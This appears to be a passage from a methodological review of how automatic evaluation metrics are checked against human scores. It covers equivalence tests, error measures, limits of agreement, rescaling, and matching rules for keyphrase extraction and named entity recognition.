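Researchers should choose the margin before they see the results, and they have justified it in several ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point human scale, which is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and smaller than the usual disagreement between annotators. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) uses 0.30 on a five-point scale, less than a tenth of the range. Its ordinary tests had found no significant difference in any of eight comparisons (lowest p = 0.086). Because that is not evidence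 of equal quality, the paper then ran equivalence tests, and all eight comparisons passed.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets the margin at a fixed fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of the variation among human annotators. A language model that replaces one of the annotators must stay within that margin. This ties the margin to differences that researchers already tolerate, but it also makes the test easier to pass when annotators are careless.

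Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. That is a poor choice for metric validation because a small sample would then justify a wide margin. For a benchmark, a better basis is the smallest gap between systems that anyone intends to interpret. If each system's bias can be anywhere between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$, the gap between two systems can be wrong by up to $2\delta$. To trust the direction of a four-point gap, a researcher therefore needs a margin below two points for each system.

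Some decisions call for only one of the two tests. A developer who does not want to overstate a system's quality needs to rule out a large positive bias but can accept a negative one. *AltRA-Test* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models that replace human annotators. Its standard test passes a model that raises agreement within a panel of annotators, while its equivalence version fails a model that raises agreement by more than the margin. The stricter version is for labels that should reflect how much people naturally vary.

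### Absolute error, squared error and limits of agreement

All these tests concern averages or distributions, so a metric can pass them and still be far off on individual documents. Error measures describe the size of the individual differences. With $h_i$ for the manual score of document $i$ and $m_i$ for its metric score, mean absolute error (MAE) and mean squared error (MSE) are

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |m_i - h_i|, \qquad \mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum (m_i - h_i)^2$$

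Across the six documents, the MAE is 0.108, so the metric is off by about 0.11 on average. The MSE is 0.0152. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 0.4 adds as much to the MSE as four errors of 0.2. When individual answers are scored yes or no, MAE and MSE both equal the share of answers on which the metric and people disagree.

Limits of agreement show how far apart two scores for one document are likely to be. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, proposed them for doctors who wanted to replace one instrument with another. The limits are

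$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,s$$

and about 95% of the differences should fall between them, provided that the differences are roughly normally distributed and their mean and spread are the same for low and high scores. For the six documents, the limits are −0.27 and +0.10.

Bland and Altman's example shows why correlation can't replace a measure of agreement. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large meter and a smaller one. The readings correlated at 0.94 and differed by 2.1 litres a minute on average, but the limits of agreement were about −80 and +76 litres a minute, too wide for clinical use. The correlation was high partly because the sample included people with very different lung function, just as a few very weak systems can raise a metric's correlation with human scores.

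The limits of agreement are estimates. With 17 people, the 95% confidence interval for the lower limit ran from −114 to −45. Six documents are far too few for a precise estimate, and the lower limit of −0.27 could plausibly be anywhere from −0.44 to −0.10.

The method became standard in medicine. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review from 2012, found that 85% of the agreement studies it covered used it. Researchers usually plot each difference against the average of the two scores, which can show patterns that a correlation does not. In an example from *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, two raters' scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.94, but the plot shows that one rater scored higher than the other at the low end of the scale and lower at the high end.

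String metrics should often produce the same pattern. A metric that marks 80% of acceptable outputs and 4% of unacceptable outputs as correct has a bias of +0.04 for a system that gets everything wrong and −0.20 for a system that gets everything right. A single pair of limits of agreement would describe neither system well.

### Three sources of squared error

Mean squared error combines three faults that have different remedies. To separate them, let $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ be the average manual and metric scores, $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_m$ their standard deviations (dividing by $n$), and $r$ their Pearson correlation. Each difference can be split into a part common to all documents and a part specific to one:

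$$m_i - h_i = (\bar m - \bar h) + \big[(m_i - \bar m) - (h_i - \bar h)\big]$$

The terms in square brackets average to zero, so the cross-product disappears when both sides are squared and averaged. This leaves

$$\mathrm{MSE} = (\bar m - \bar h)^2 + \sigma_m^2 + \sigma_h^2 - 2r\sigma_m\sigma_h$$

Since $\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_h^2$ equals $(\sigma_m - \sigma_h)^2 + 2\sigma_m\sigma_h$, the result can be written as

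$$\mathrm{MSE} = (\bar m - \bar h)^2 + (\sigma_m - \sigma_h)^2 + 2\sigma_m\sigma_h(1 - r)$$

The three terms measure the error from a wrong average, a wrong spread and imperfect correlation. For the six documents, the standard deviation is 0.157 for the manual scores and 0.097 for the metric scores, and $r$ is 0.88. The terms are 0.0078, 0.0037 and 0.0037, so about half of the squared error comes from the low average.

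Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, use this decomposition to explain why the squared error of a model learning to predict a number often keeps falling long after its correlation with the correct values has stopped rising. Training is still correcting the average and spread of the predictions, but it no longer improves how well they separate high cases from low ones. Likewise, a metric may have a lower squared error than another only because its average score is closer to the human average.

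### What remains after rescaling

A researcher can remove the first two faults by replacing each metric score $m$ with $a + bm$. The best intercept, $a = \bar h - b\bar m$, makes the averages equal. The remaining error is then

$$\sigma_h^2 + b^2\sigma_m^2 - 2br\sigma_m\sigma_h$$

which is smallest when $b = r\sigma_h/\sigma_m$. Substituting this value gives

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{rescaled}} = \sigma_h^2(1 - r^2)$$

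The metric's original average and spread have dropped out. Only the variance of the human scores and the correlation remain, and the human variance is the same for every metric scored on those documents. The metric with the higher Pearson correlation therefore always has the lower error after rescaling, however biased it was before. (This assumes positive correlations. A negative one would turn the metric upside down.)

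Suppose the manual scores and two metrics all have a standard deviation of 0.2. The first metric has no bias and a correlation of 0.6 with the manual scores, while the second scores everything 0.3 too low on average but has a correlation of 0.9. Their mean squared errors are 0.032 and 0.098, so the first metric's error is about a third of the second's. Rescaling each metric linearly to fit the manual scores reduces the errors to 0.026 and 0.008, and the second metric's error is then less than a third of the first's.

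Economists have met the same conflict in forecasting. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, split a forecast's loss into miscalibration, which linear rescaling can remove, and discrimination, which measures how much better the rescaled forecast is than a constant. They compared two forecasts of daily stock-market variance from 2008 to 2022. The better forecast had a loss of 1.775 and the other 2.522, but a standard calibration test rejected only the better one. Miscalibration added only 0.034 to the better forecast's loss, far less than that forecast's advantage of about 0.78 in discrimination. A researcher who rejects a metric because it fails a test for bias can likewise discard the better metric.

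Rescaling a metric to minimise squared error gives scores with a standard deviation of $r\sigma_h$, which is smaller than that of the manual scores unless the correlation is perfect. With enough documents, the rescaled metric can therefore fail a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test because its scores are too close to their average. Setting $b = \sigma_h/\sigma_m$ instead would match the standard deviation of the manual scores but raise the mean squared error to $2\sigma_h^2(1-r)$.

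### When rescaling is legitimate

The formula describes the documents used to fit the line, so the researcher has to estimate $a$ and $b$ on one set of documents and measure the error on another. Rescaling reduces the MSE on the six documents from 0.0152 to 0.0056, but a line fitted to so few points partly fits random variation. Even if the true relationship is a straight line, the average error on new documents would be at least twice as large as on the original six. With 200 documents, the difference would be only about 2%. Flexible curves need more data, and Dimitriadis and Puke prefer straight lines partly because straight lines overfit less.

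The line must also hold for the systems the researcher wants to score, which is harder to guarantee. In the results of Kamalloo and colleagues, dividing exact-match scores by 0.78 corrects the score of the retrieval system DPR, but it raises zero-shot InstructGPT's score only from 12.6% to about 16%, when its manual score is 71.4%. The 0.78 ratio depends on how DPR words its answers, so it is not a fixed property of exact match.

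A researcher can test for this by fitting the line on some systems and checking it on others, especially ones that answer in a different style. If the line doesn't fit the other systems, each system needs its own manual scores, which researchers also use to correct a benchmark average. Rescaling doesn't help when the only aim is to rank systems, because applying the same rising line to all of them leaves their order unchanged.

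### Three invented metrics

Three contrived metrics show how much a metric's apparent agreement with manual scores depends on the measure used. Suppose people have scored 80 documents, ten at each of the values 0.30, 0.35 and so on up to 0.65, with a mean of 0.475 and a standard deviation of 0.115. The "shuffled" metric assigns the same 80 scores to the documents at random, and its figures are averages over many shuffles. The "shifted" metric gives each document its manual score minus 0.2, and the "constant" metric gives every document 0.475.

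| Measure | Shuffled | Shifted | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with people | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| Wilcoxon test | passes | fails | passes |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | passes ($D$ = 0) | fails ($D$ = 0.5) | fails ($D$ = 0.5) |
| Equivalence test, margin 0.05 | passes | fails | passes |
| Mean absolute error | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Mean squared error | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.013 |
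| Limits of agreement | −0.32 to +0.32 | −0.20 to −0.20 | −0.23 to +0.23 |
| Squared error after rescaling | 0.013 | 0 | 0.013 |

The shuffled metric passes all three tests even though its scores are useless for ranking. Even the equivalence test does not detect this, because it checks only the average difference, which is exactly zero.

The shifted metric is always 0.20 below the human score, so adding 0.20 reproduces the human scores exactly. Yet it fails all three tests and has the highest absolute and squared errors of the three metrics, higher even than those of random shuffling. Among the error measures, only the limits of agreement and the error after rescaling show how closely it follows the human scores. Both limits are −0.20 because the error is the same for every document.

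The constant has the lowest squared error before rescaling because its error equals the variance of the manual scores, 0.013, while the shift alone adds 0.2², or 0.04. Any metric whose bias is larger than the standard deviation of the manual scores will have a higher squared error than the constant, however well it ranks the documents. The variance of the manual scores is therefore a useful baseline to report beside a metric's squared error. For the six documents, this variance is 0.0247, so their metric, with a squared error of 0.0152, has a lower error than a constant even without rescaling.

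Because a bad metric can score well on either measure alone, some researchers use two in sequence. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first requires a model grader to reach a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. It then measures chance-corrected agreement with Cohen's kappa and compares the result with the agreement among human scorers. The minimum correlation would exclude the shuffled and constant metrics, and the kappa comparison can catch a grader whose scores correlate with human scores but are consistently too strict.

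### Which measure serves which decision

| Decision | Suitable measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two systems | Kendall's or Spearman's coefficient over systems | Any bias that all systems share |
| Finding out whether a metric is too strict or too lenient on average | Mean difference with a confidence interval, or the Wilcoxon test | Errors that cancel out |
| Reporting the metric's average in place of the manual average | Equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance | Large errors on single documents |
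| Estimating how many documents fall below a pass mark | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic $D$ | Which documents they are |
| Relying on the score of a single document | Limits of agreement | Changes in the error between low and high scores |
| Choosing a metric to use without correction | Mean absolute or squared error, beside that of a constant | Bias that would be easy to remove |
| Choosing a metric to rescale | Pearson's coefficient, then squared error on new documents and systems | Changes in the relationship for systems outside the test |

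## Exact, partial and averaged matching tested on keyphrases

Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas compared three automatic metrics with manual scores, and a different one did best by rank correlation, by significance test and by error measure. The manual scores came from their own judgements of the phrases that KP-Miner and MultipartiteRank returned for 50 articles. For each article, they compared the manual F1@10 with exact match over phrases, word-set partial match, and the average of the two.

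| System | Metric | Spearman's ρ | Wilcoxon p-value | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KP-Miner | Exact | 0.64 | below 0.00001 | 0.060 |
| KP-Miner | Partial | 0.35 | 0.090 | 0.031 |
| KP-Miner | Average | 0.49 | 0.0001 | 0.026 |
| MultipartiteRank | Exact | 0.34 | below 0.00001 | 0.055 |
| MultipartiteRank | Partial | 0.20 | 0.322 | 0.032 |
| MultipartiteRank | Average | 0.26 | 0.001 | 0.028 |

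For both systems, exact match ranked the articles most similarly to the readers, partial match was the only metric whose scores did not differ significantly from the manual ones, and the average of the two had the lowest squared error. Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas considered the squared error the most important of these results and advised researchers to compare systems by the average.

### Three articles scored by hand

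The review works through MultipartiteRank's output for three articles, which helps to explain the split. One article, about algorithms for hypergraphs, has the gold phrases "hypergraph", "3-hitting set", "exact algorithm" and "minimum transversal". MultipartiteRank returned ten phrases, including "minimum transversals", "3hitting set problem", "rank3 hypergraphs", "algorithms", "time" and "number". After stemming, exact match finds one correct phrase, for an F1 of 0.14. Partial match finds six of the seven gold words among the 13 words returned, for an F1 of 0.60.

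Suppose a reader accepts the three specific phrases and rejects the rest. If recall is the number of accepted phrases divided by the number of gold phrases, the manual F1 is 2 × 3 / (10 + 4), or 0.43. Exact match is 0.29 too low and partial match is 0.17 too high, partly because partial match counts the word "algorithm" on its own as a match. Their average, 0.37, is close to the manual score because the two errors partly cancel.

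For an article on automata, exact match and partial match both give lower scores than manual scoring, so averaging them doesn't help. Exact match gives an F1 of 0.22 and partial match 0.19, while the manual F1 is 0.44 if a reader accepts "mso", "pebbles", "automata" and "pebble automata". Partial match is lower than exact match because the long gold phrases that the system missed, such as "monadic second-order logic", add several missing words each. Neither metric recognises "mso", which the system returned, as the abbreviation of that phrase.

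In the last example, the gold phrases are "sampling", "matrix algorithms" and "low-rank approximation". The system returned "low-rank approximations" and, as separate entries, "matrix" and "algorithm". Exact match gives 0.15, which Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas consider close to the system's real performance. Partial match gives 0.42 because it treats the two stray words as if the system had found the phrase. (The review prints the abstract of an unrelated paper next to this example, but its arithmetic is correct for the phrases listed.)

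Exact match therefore scores nearly every article too low. The Wilcoxon test detects this easily, but articles with many good phrases still tend to score higher than articles with few. Partial match scores some articles too high and others too low. These errors largely cancel out in the mean, so the test finds no significant difference, but they change how the articles rank.

### How much of the average's success is arithmetic

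Averaging two metrics reduces squared error even when neither metric is any good. Let $E$, $P$ and $H$ be the exact, partial and manual scores of one article. The error of the average is half the sum of the two errors, and squaring it gives

$$\left(\frac{(E-H)+(P-H)}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{(E-H)^2+(P-H)^2}{2}-\frac{(E-P)^2}{4}$$

Taking the mean over all articles gives

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{average}} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_E+\mathrm{MSE}_P}{2}-\frac{1}{4}\,\overline{(E-P)^2}$$

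where the bar denotes a mean. The last term doesn't contain the manual scores at all. The further apart two metrics are, the more their average improves on the mean of their squared errors, whatever the readers decided.

For KP-Miner, the squared errors of exact and partial match have a mean of 0.0455, while the squared error of their average is 0.0264. The difference of 0.0192 implies that the exact and partial scores for the same article were typically 0.28 apart. For MultipartiteRank, they were about 0.25 apart.

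The identity guarantees only that the average's squared error is below the mean of the two metrics' squared errors. For the average to beat partial match as well, the mean squared gap between the metrics must be more than twice the difference between their squared errors. The gap was 0.077 for KP-Miner, against a threshold of 0.057, and 0.062 for MultipartiteRank, against a threshold of 0.044. The average's win over partial match was therefore a finding about these articles and not a result of the identity alone, though the margin was smaller than over exact match.

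The argument gives no reason to prefer equal weights. The best weights for these 50 articles, calculated from the published figures, are about one third for exact match and two thirds for partial match with both systems. These weights would have lowered the squared error only slightly, to 0.024 and 0.026.

### What remains when the bias is removed

A constant bias is easy to correct, so it is useful to compare the metrics without it. Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas do not report the average differences, but we can estimate them roughly from the p-values and squared errors by treating the Wilcoxon test as a t-test. In these estimates, partial match is slightly too high, which fits their box plots, and the average of exact and partial match is too low. The average's bias is the mean of the exact-match and partial-match biases, so we can calculate the exact-match bias from the other two.

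| System | Metric | Estimated bias | Squared error | Squared error without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KP-Miner | Exact | −0.20 | 0.060 | 0.021 |
| KP-Miner | Partial | +0.04 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| KP-Miner | Average | −0.08 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| MultipartiteRank | Exact | −0.17 | 0.055 | 0.027 |
| MultipartiteRank | Partial | +0.02 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| MultipartiteRank | Average | −0.07 | 0.028 | 0.023 |

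On these estimates, exact match goes from the worst of the three to almost level with the average, and partial match becomes the worst. Most of the average's lead over exact match therefore comes from a bias that is easy to remove. After rescaling, the metric with the highest Pearson correlation would perform best. The experiment reports only Spearman's coefficient, which is highest for exact match on both systems, so exact match is the most likely to perform best.

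The estimates also show that the Wilcoxon result is weak evidence for partial match. The 90% interval for partial match's bias runs from about 0 to 0.08 for KP-Miner and from −0.02 to 0.07 for MultipartiteRank, so partial match would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 for either system.

Even the average of exact and partial matching predicts the manual score of a single article poorly. Its root mean squared error is 0.16 for KP-Miner and 0.17 for MultipartiteRank. If the standard deviation of the manual scores were below these values, predicting the mean manual score for every article would give a lower squared error than any of the three metrics. The review does not give the standard deviation.

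### How certain the correlations are

With 50 articles, the 95% intervals for Spearman's coefficient are wide:

| Metric | KP-Miner | MultipartiteRank |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.41 to 0.79 | 0.06 to 0.57 |
| Partial | 0.07 to 0.58 | −0.08 to 0.46 |
| Average | 0.23 to 0.69 | −0.03 to 0.50 |

The intervals overlap for every pair of metrics, but this does not settle whether two metrics differ. Williams's test could settle it for exact and partial match, but it requires the correlation between them, which the review does not report. For KP-Miner, exact match is significantly better than partial match (at the 5% level, two-sided) if the two metrics correlate at about 0.2 or more, which is likely because every exactly matched phrase also adds its words to the partial score. For MultipartiteRank, the correlation would have to be nearly 0.9 for the difference to be significant.

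The evidence that exact match orders articles better is therefore fairly good for one system and weak for the other. For MultipartiteRank, the data do not rule out that partial match and the average order the articles no better than chance.

### What the manual scores leave open

The two scorers also wrote the review. They do not report whether they knew which system had produced each phrase, or how often they disagreed. A phrase counted as correct only if both accepted it, so every disagreement lowered the manual score and made exact match look less strict than it would have against a single scorer.

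The review also does not explain how recall treats an accepted phrase that is not on the gold list. In the hypergraph example, dividing the three accepted phrases by the four gold phrases gave a manual F1 of 0.43. Adding the two unlisted phrases to the gold list instead would make recall 3/6 and F1 0.38. The difference grows with the number of accepted phrases. If readers accept eight phrases for an article with five gold phrases, the first method gives an impossible recall of 1.6. The choice of method raises or lowers the manual scores, which changes every bias and squared error in the experiment, but it should affect the correlations less.

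A more basic limitation is that all the correlations were calculated across articles, while most researchers want to know whether KP-Miner is better than another system. With two systems there is only one pair to rank, and the review does not report their average manual scores. The advice to use the average when comparing systems is therefore based on an experiment that did not test how well any metric compares them.

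### The choice of rule changes the winner

The review's main results show how much depends on the rule. These are the F1@10 scores of nine extraction methods on 500N-KPCrowd, a collection of news stories, with the average added:

| Method | Exact | Partial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TfIdf2 | 0.180 | 0.217 | 0.199 |
| TfIdf | 0.179 | 0.247 | 0.213 |
| MultipartiteRank | 0.156 | 0.315 | 0.236 |
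| TopicRank | 0.148 | 0.318 | 0.233 |
| PositionRank | 0.145 | 0.264 | 0.205 |
| KP-Miner | 0.143 | 0.169 | 0.156 |
| YAKE | 0.107 | 0.256 | 0.182 |
| SingleRank | 0.096 | 0.328 | 0.212 |
| RAKE | 0.064 | 0.077 | 0.071 |

TfIdf2 ranks first under exact match, SingleRank under partial match and MultipartiteRank under the average. TfIdf favours phrases that are frequent in a document but rare in others, and TfIdf2 is the reviewers' variant of it. Exact and partial match rank 18 of the 36 pairs of methods in opposite orders, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0. No readers scored the output on this collection, so the experiment cannot show which ranking is right.

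Exact and partial matching agree better on the Krapivin collection, which supplied the 50 articles. They rank ten of the 45 pairs of methods in opposite orders. KP-Miner comes first under both, but plain TfIdf falls from third under exact match to eighth under partial match.

Partial match generally raises the scores of graph-based methods such as MultipartiteRank. The clearest case is SingleRank, which scores 0.026 on Krapivin under exact match and 0.290 under partial match. SingleRank ranks a phrase by the sum of its words' scores, which favours long phrases, and a long phrase can contain many gold words without being identical to any gold phrase.

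Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas find the partial-match rankings more reasonable because more of the recent methods outperform the TfIdf baseline. But this assumes the recent methods are better, which is what the evaluation is meant to test.

### Earlier attempts to give credit for near misses

Keyphrase researchers had spent more than 20 years trying to decide what counts as a match. Turney (1997), in *Extraction of Keyphrases from Text*, compared the output of four programs with keyphrases written mostly by the documents' authors. A program's phrase matched if it had the same sequence of word stems as one of those keyphrases. "Neural networks" therefore matched "neural network", but "networks" did not, because there are many kinds of network.

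Under this rule, phrases did not match if their words were in a different order or one was missing. But words with different meanings could match, because Turney preferred an aggressive stemmer, which reduced both "police" and "policy" to "pol". The rule also penalised programs designed for another purpose. Microsoft Word 97, one of the four programs, always returned single words, but more than half of the authors' keyphrases in the journal articles had at least two words.

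Turney also explained that plain accuracy would be useless for this task. A typical journal article has about 2,500 candidate phrases, of which about six are gold phrases, so a program that returned nothing would classify 99.76% of the candidates correctly. The F-measure ignores correctly rejected phrases and scores that program zero.

Zesch and Gurevych (2009), in *Approximate Matching for Evaluating Keyphrase Extraction*, asked four judges which near misses should count as matches. For each of 566 pairs of gold and returned phrases, drawn from three collections, the judges decided whether the returned phrase could replace the gold one. They did not see the documents and were told to reject a pair when in doubt.

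| Type of near miss | Example (gold / returned) | Pairs | All four judges accept | At least three accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural or singular form | performance metric / performance metrics | 53 | 96% | 96% |
| Returned phrase contains the gold phrase | scheduling / real-time scheduling | 274 | 58% | 80% |
| Returned phrase is part of the gold phrase | topic importance / topic | 239 | 31% | 44% |

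Extra words did much less harm than missing ones. Fragments were often too general, even when they kept the gold phrase's main noun. At least three judges accepted only 52% of the fragments that kept the main noun and 35% of those that lost it, such as "tuberculosis" for "tuberculosis cases". Zesch and Gurevych therefore counted plurals and longer phrases as matches, but did not count fragments. At least three judges approved 83% of the pairs that this rule accepted, so about one in six was a false match by that standard.

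The 2019 experiment used word-set partial match, which gives credit for the kind of fragment that these judges mostly rejected. This is probably one reason the metric ranked the articles poorly.

Zesch and Gurevych's looser rule also narrowed the gap between two systems. On a collection of long scientific papers, the trained system Kea scored 0.21 and the best TfIdf configuration 0.13 under exact matching, compared with 0.25 and 0.22 under approximate matching. Zesch and Gurevych concluded that exact matching had exaggerated Kea's advantage. That is plausible, but they did not check it against manual scores for the two systems.

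A year later, Kim, Baldwin and Kan, in *Evaluating N-gram based Evaluation Metrics for Automatic Keyphrase Extraction*, tested how well metrics could grade near misses. Four graduate students rated pairs of overlapping phrases from 0, for no shared meaning, to 4, for the same meaning. These are the Spearman correlations with the average rating:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Shared words divided by the length of the longer phrase | 0.48 |
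| One student against the average of the others | 0.45 |
| NIST | 0.34 |
| BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE | 0.32 to 0.33 |
| Shared words, weighted towards the end of the phrase | 0.28 |
| Similarity of web search results | 0.21 |

The simplest rule did best and agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other. Kim and colleagues call this rule R-precision and credit it to Zesch and Gurevych, who instead use the name for the precision of a ranked list cut off at the number of gold phrases.

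The weighted version was meant to reflect that the last word of an English noun phrase usually carries its main meaning. Overall, the weighting reduced agreement with human judgement. It matched or slightly beat the unweighted rule only when Kim and colleagues analysed overlaps at the beginning, middle and end of phrases separately. Venturini and Kinkel (2026), in *Meaning in Order, Order in Meaning*, nevertheless cite the study as evidence that such weighting improves agreement.

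The experiment is a weak test of exact match, which would have scored every pair 0. It shows that counting shared words can grade near misses reasonably well once a program has found them. Scoring a whole list of phrases is harder, because the program must also identify which returned phrases are near misses at all, and unrelated phrases can share words such as "algorithm" and "set".

### The average in use

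Joshi, Balachandran and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Keyphrase Extraction via Interpretable Neural Networks*, adopted the average on the advice of the 2019 review. They used it to evaluate INSPECT, a method that trains a model to predict a document's topic and returns the phrases that influenced the prediction most. On SciERC, a collection of scientific abstracts, each rule again picks a different winner:

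| Method | Exact | Partial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKE-CCRank | 0.358 | 0.480 | 0.419 |
| TopicRank | 0.253 | 0.568 | 0.411 |
| INSPECT | 0.311 | 0.552 | 0.432 |

INSPECT ranks first under the average because it ranks second under both exact and partial matching. It would still rank first with unequal weights, as long as the weight on exact match was between about 0.21 and 0.60. But its average score is only 0.012 higher than UKE-CCRank's, and UKE-CCRank scores 0.048 higher than INSPECT under exact match.

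The 2019 experiment offers less support for this use than it may seem to, because its evidence for the average was a lower error on single articles, while the comparison here is between systems. The partial-match rules also differ: Joshi and colleagues measured the overlap between marked stretches of text, so a word's position mattered, which it did not under the 2019 rule.

### A larger test of the metrics

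Most keyphrase papers did not use partial matching. In *KPEVAL*, Wu, Yin and Chang (2023) reviewed 76 recent papers and found that 75 used exact matching and 51 used nothing else.

They then ran a larger comparison with human judgement than the 2019 one. They collected keyphrases from five systems, including OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5, for each of 50 computer-science abstracts from the KP20k collection and 50 news articles from KPTimes. Three crowdworkers rated how similar each returned phrase was to the closest gold phrase, and each gold phrase to the closest returned one. The ratings were fairly consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of about 0.75.

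Wu and colleagues combined the ratings into a human F1 for each list and compared it with seven metrics, using Kendall's tau. Researchers had been proposing ways to loosen exact match for more than a decade, but the gain in agreement with people was negligible. Accepting any phrase that contained a gold phrase, or lay inside one, gave only slightly better agreement than exact match on both collections. R-precision with approximate matching and a score that combines shared words with edit distance both did worse than exact match.

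The paper's own metric, SemF1, performed best, with a tau more than 0.15 higher than those of the existing metrics. It compares phrases by meaning, using a language model to turn each phrase into a vector, called an embedding, so that phrases with similar meanings have similar vectors. Semantic precision is the average similarity between each returned phrase and its closest gold phrase, and semantic recall is the average similarity between each gold phrase and its closest returned phrase. SemF1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

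Much of this depends on the embedding. In a test on single phrases, exact match had a tau of 0.59 on KP20k and 0.68 on KPTimes. The embedding used in SemF1 scored higher, at 0.74 and 0.79, but the embedding from another language model, SpanBERT, scored lower than exact match, at 0.56 and 0.65. Wu and colleagues trained the SemF1 embedding on keyphrases including those in the training sets of both collections, so it may do less well in other fields.

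Wu and colleagues' crowdworkers compared phrases with the gold list, whereas in the 2019 experiment Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas judged relevance to the article and could accept good phrases that the list lacked. Metrics that use only the gold list should therefore agree more closely with the crowdworkers' judgements. Wu and colleagues also did not test word-set partial match or its average with exact match, so their results neither confirm nor refute the 2019 recommendation.

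### Keyphrases written by language models

Keyphrases missing from the gold lists matter more for language models, which can write keyphrases that never appear in the document. Wu and colleagues concluded that earlier evaluations had underestimated these models, much as exact match underestimated InstructGPT in question answering.

*An Analysis of Datasets, Metrics and Models in Keyphrase Generation* (2025) objects to scoring against a single gold list, because the list is probably incomplete and may not suit the purpose. For example, phrases that index a document well don't necessarily help a person read it. The paper suggests measuring how much the keyphrases improve document search, or testing whether language models can judge them.

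Venturini and Kinkel propose another embedding-based metric, which scores only as many of the top phrases as there are gold phrases. Their motivating example is an article whose gold phrases were "mobile ad hoc networks", "optimal stopping theory" and "quality information delivery". A system's top three phrases were "mobile", "information" and "networks". R-precision with substring matching gave these phrases a perfect 1.0, because each word lies inside a gold phrase, while the new metric gave them 0.25.

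In another of their examples, the gold phrase is "fuzzy strongly semiopen set" and the system returns "fuzzy less strongly semiopen set". Substring matching gives no credit, while the new metric gives the list 0.66. Venturini and Kinkel see this as an advantage of the metric, but in mathematics a word like "less" often defines a different object, so a specialist might well reject the phrase. Venturini and Kinkel acknowledge that they have not yet compared the metric with human judgements. The only language model among their eight systems was GPT-3.5, as in the 2023 experiment, and far more capable models have since replaced it.

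## How much credit a near miss deserves

Word overlap is a good guide to partial credit when every word in the answer matters about equally. Suppose the gold label for a disease's symptoms is "fever, cough, headache, nausea, rash" and a system writes "fatigue" instead of "headache". Token F1 is 0.8, and a reader would also say that four of the five symptoms are right. If the gold label is "take 5 mg twice daily" and the system answers "take 50 mg twice daily", token F1 is again 0.8, but the answer gives ten times the correct dose. A wrong date or a missing "not" can also make an answer seriously wrong even when most of its words match the gold label.

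### Names with the wrong boundary

A named entity recognition system finds names in a text and gives each one a type, such as "drug" or "brand". It can get the type right but include a word too many, or find the exact name and get the type wrong. Chinchor and Sundheim, in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, describe how a 1993 competition in information extraction handled such cases. Its scoring program, which sometimes asked a person to decide, put near matches in a category of their own and gave them half credit:

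$$P = \frac{\text{correct} + 0.5 \times \text{partial}}{\text{returned}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{correct} + 0.5 \times \text{partial}}{\text{gold}}$$

Twenty years later, in *SemEval-2013 Task 9*, Segura-Bedmar, Martínez and Herrero-Zazo (2013) used four rules to score systems that look for drug names. They thought strict scoring alone might be too restrictive, because a partly matched name can still help a program that searches for drug interactions. The software package nervaluate implements the four rules and illustrates them with a system that returns "of warfarin" when the gold label is "warfarin". The last column shows the result when the system returns exactly "warfarin" but labels it a brand.

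| Rule | What has to match | "of warfarin", drug | "warfarin", brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Boundaries and type | 0 | 0 |
| Exact boundary | Boundaries | 0 | 1 |
| Partial boundary | Some overlap (half credit unless exact) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Type | Type, with some overlap | 1 | 0 |

Under strict scoring, a near miss can lower a system's score more than returning nothing. Skeptric's *How not to Evaluate NER Systems* (2023) points out that F1 counts a near miss as two errors, a wrong name returned and a gold name missed. Suppose a text names ten drugs and a system finds nine of them exactly. If it returns nothing for the tenth, its F1 is 0.947. If it returns "of warfarin", strict F1 falls to 0.90, while half credit gives 0.95. A near miss raises F1 only if its credit is more than half of the system's F1 without it, so half credit always raises F1.

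The choice of rule also changed the winner in 2013. The WBI team's best run led under the strict rule, with an F1 of 0.715 against 0.648 for UTurku's best run, and under both boundary rules. Under the type rule, UTurku came first with 0.777 and WBI scored 0.748. WBI was better at finding where a name starts and ends, while UTurku was better at finding a name's approximate location and correct type. The scores don't measure which of these strengths mattered more to users.

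### Which near misses a doctor accepted

Nejadgholi, Fraser and De Bruijn (2020), in *Extensive Error Analysis and a Learning-Based Evaluation of Medical Entity Recognition Systems*, had a medical doctor grade one system's near misses on a five-point scale. These were all 5,296 cases in which the system had given a medical term the right type but the wrong boundaries. For each case, the doctor saw the sentence, the gold label and the system's version.

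| Doctor's verdict | Gold label / returned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More complete than the gold label | drugs / Alzheimer's drugs | almost 40% |
| As good, or slightly less complete | normal HaCaT lines / HaCaT lines | about 30% |
| Correct, but lacks something important | injury of lung / injury | 21% |
| Wrong | gene transfer / gene | 9% |

Strict scoring counts all of these as wrong, although the doctor fully accepted about 70% of them. As with keyphrases, extra words did less harm than missing ones. Whether the cases in the third row deserve credit depends on the use. "Injury" is good enough for counting injuries, but not for finding patients with damaged lungs.

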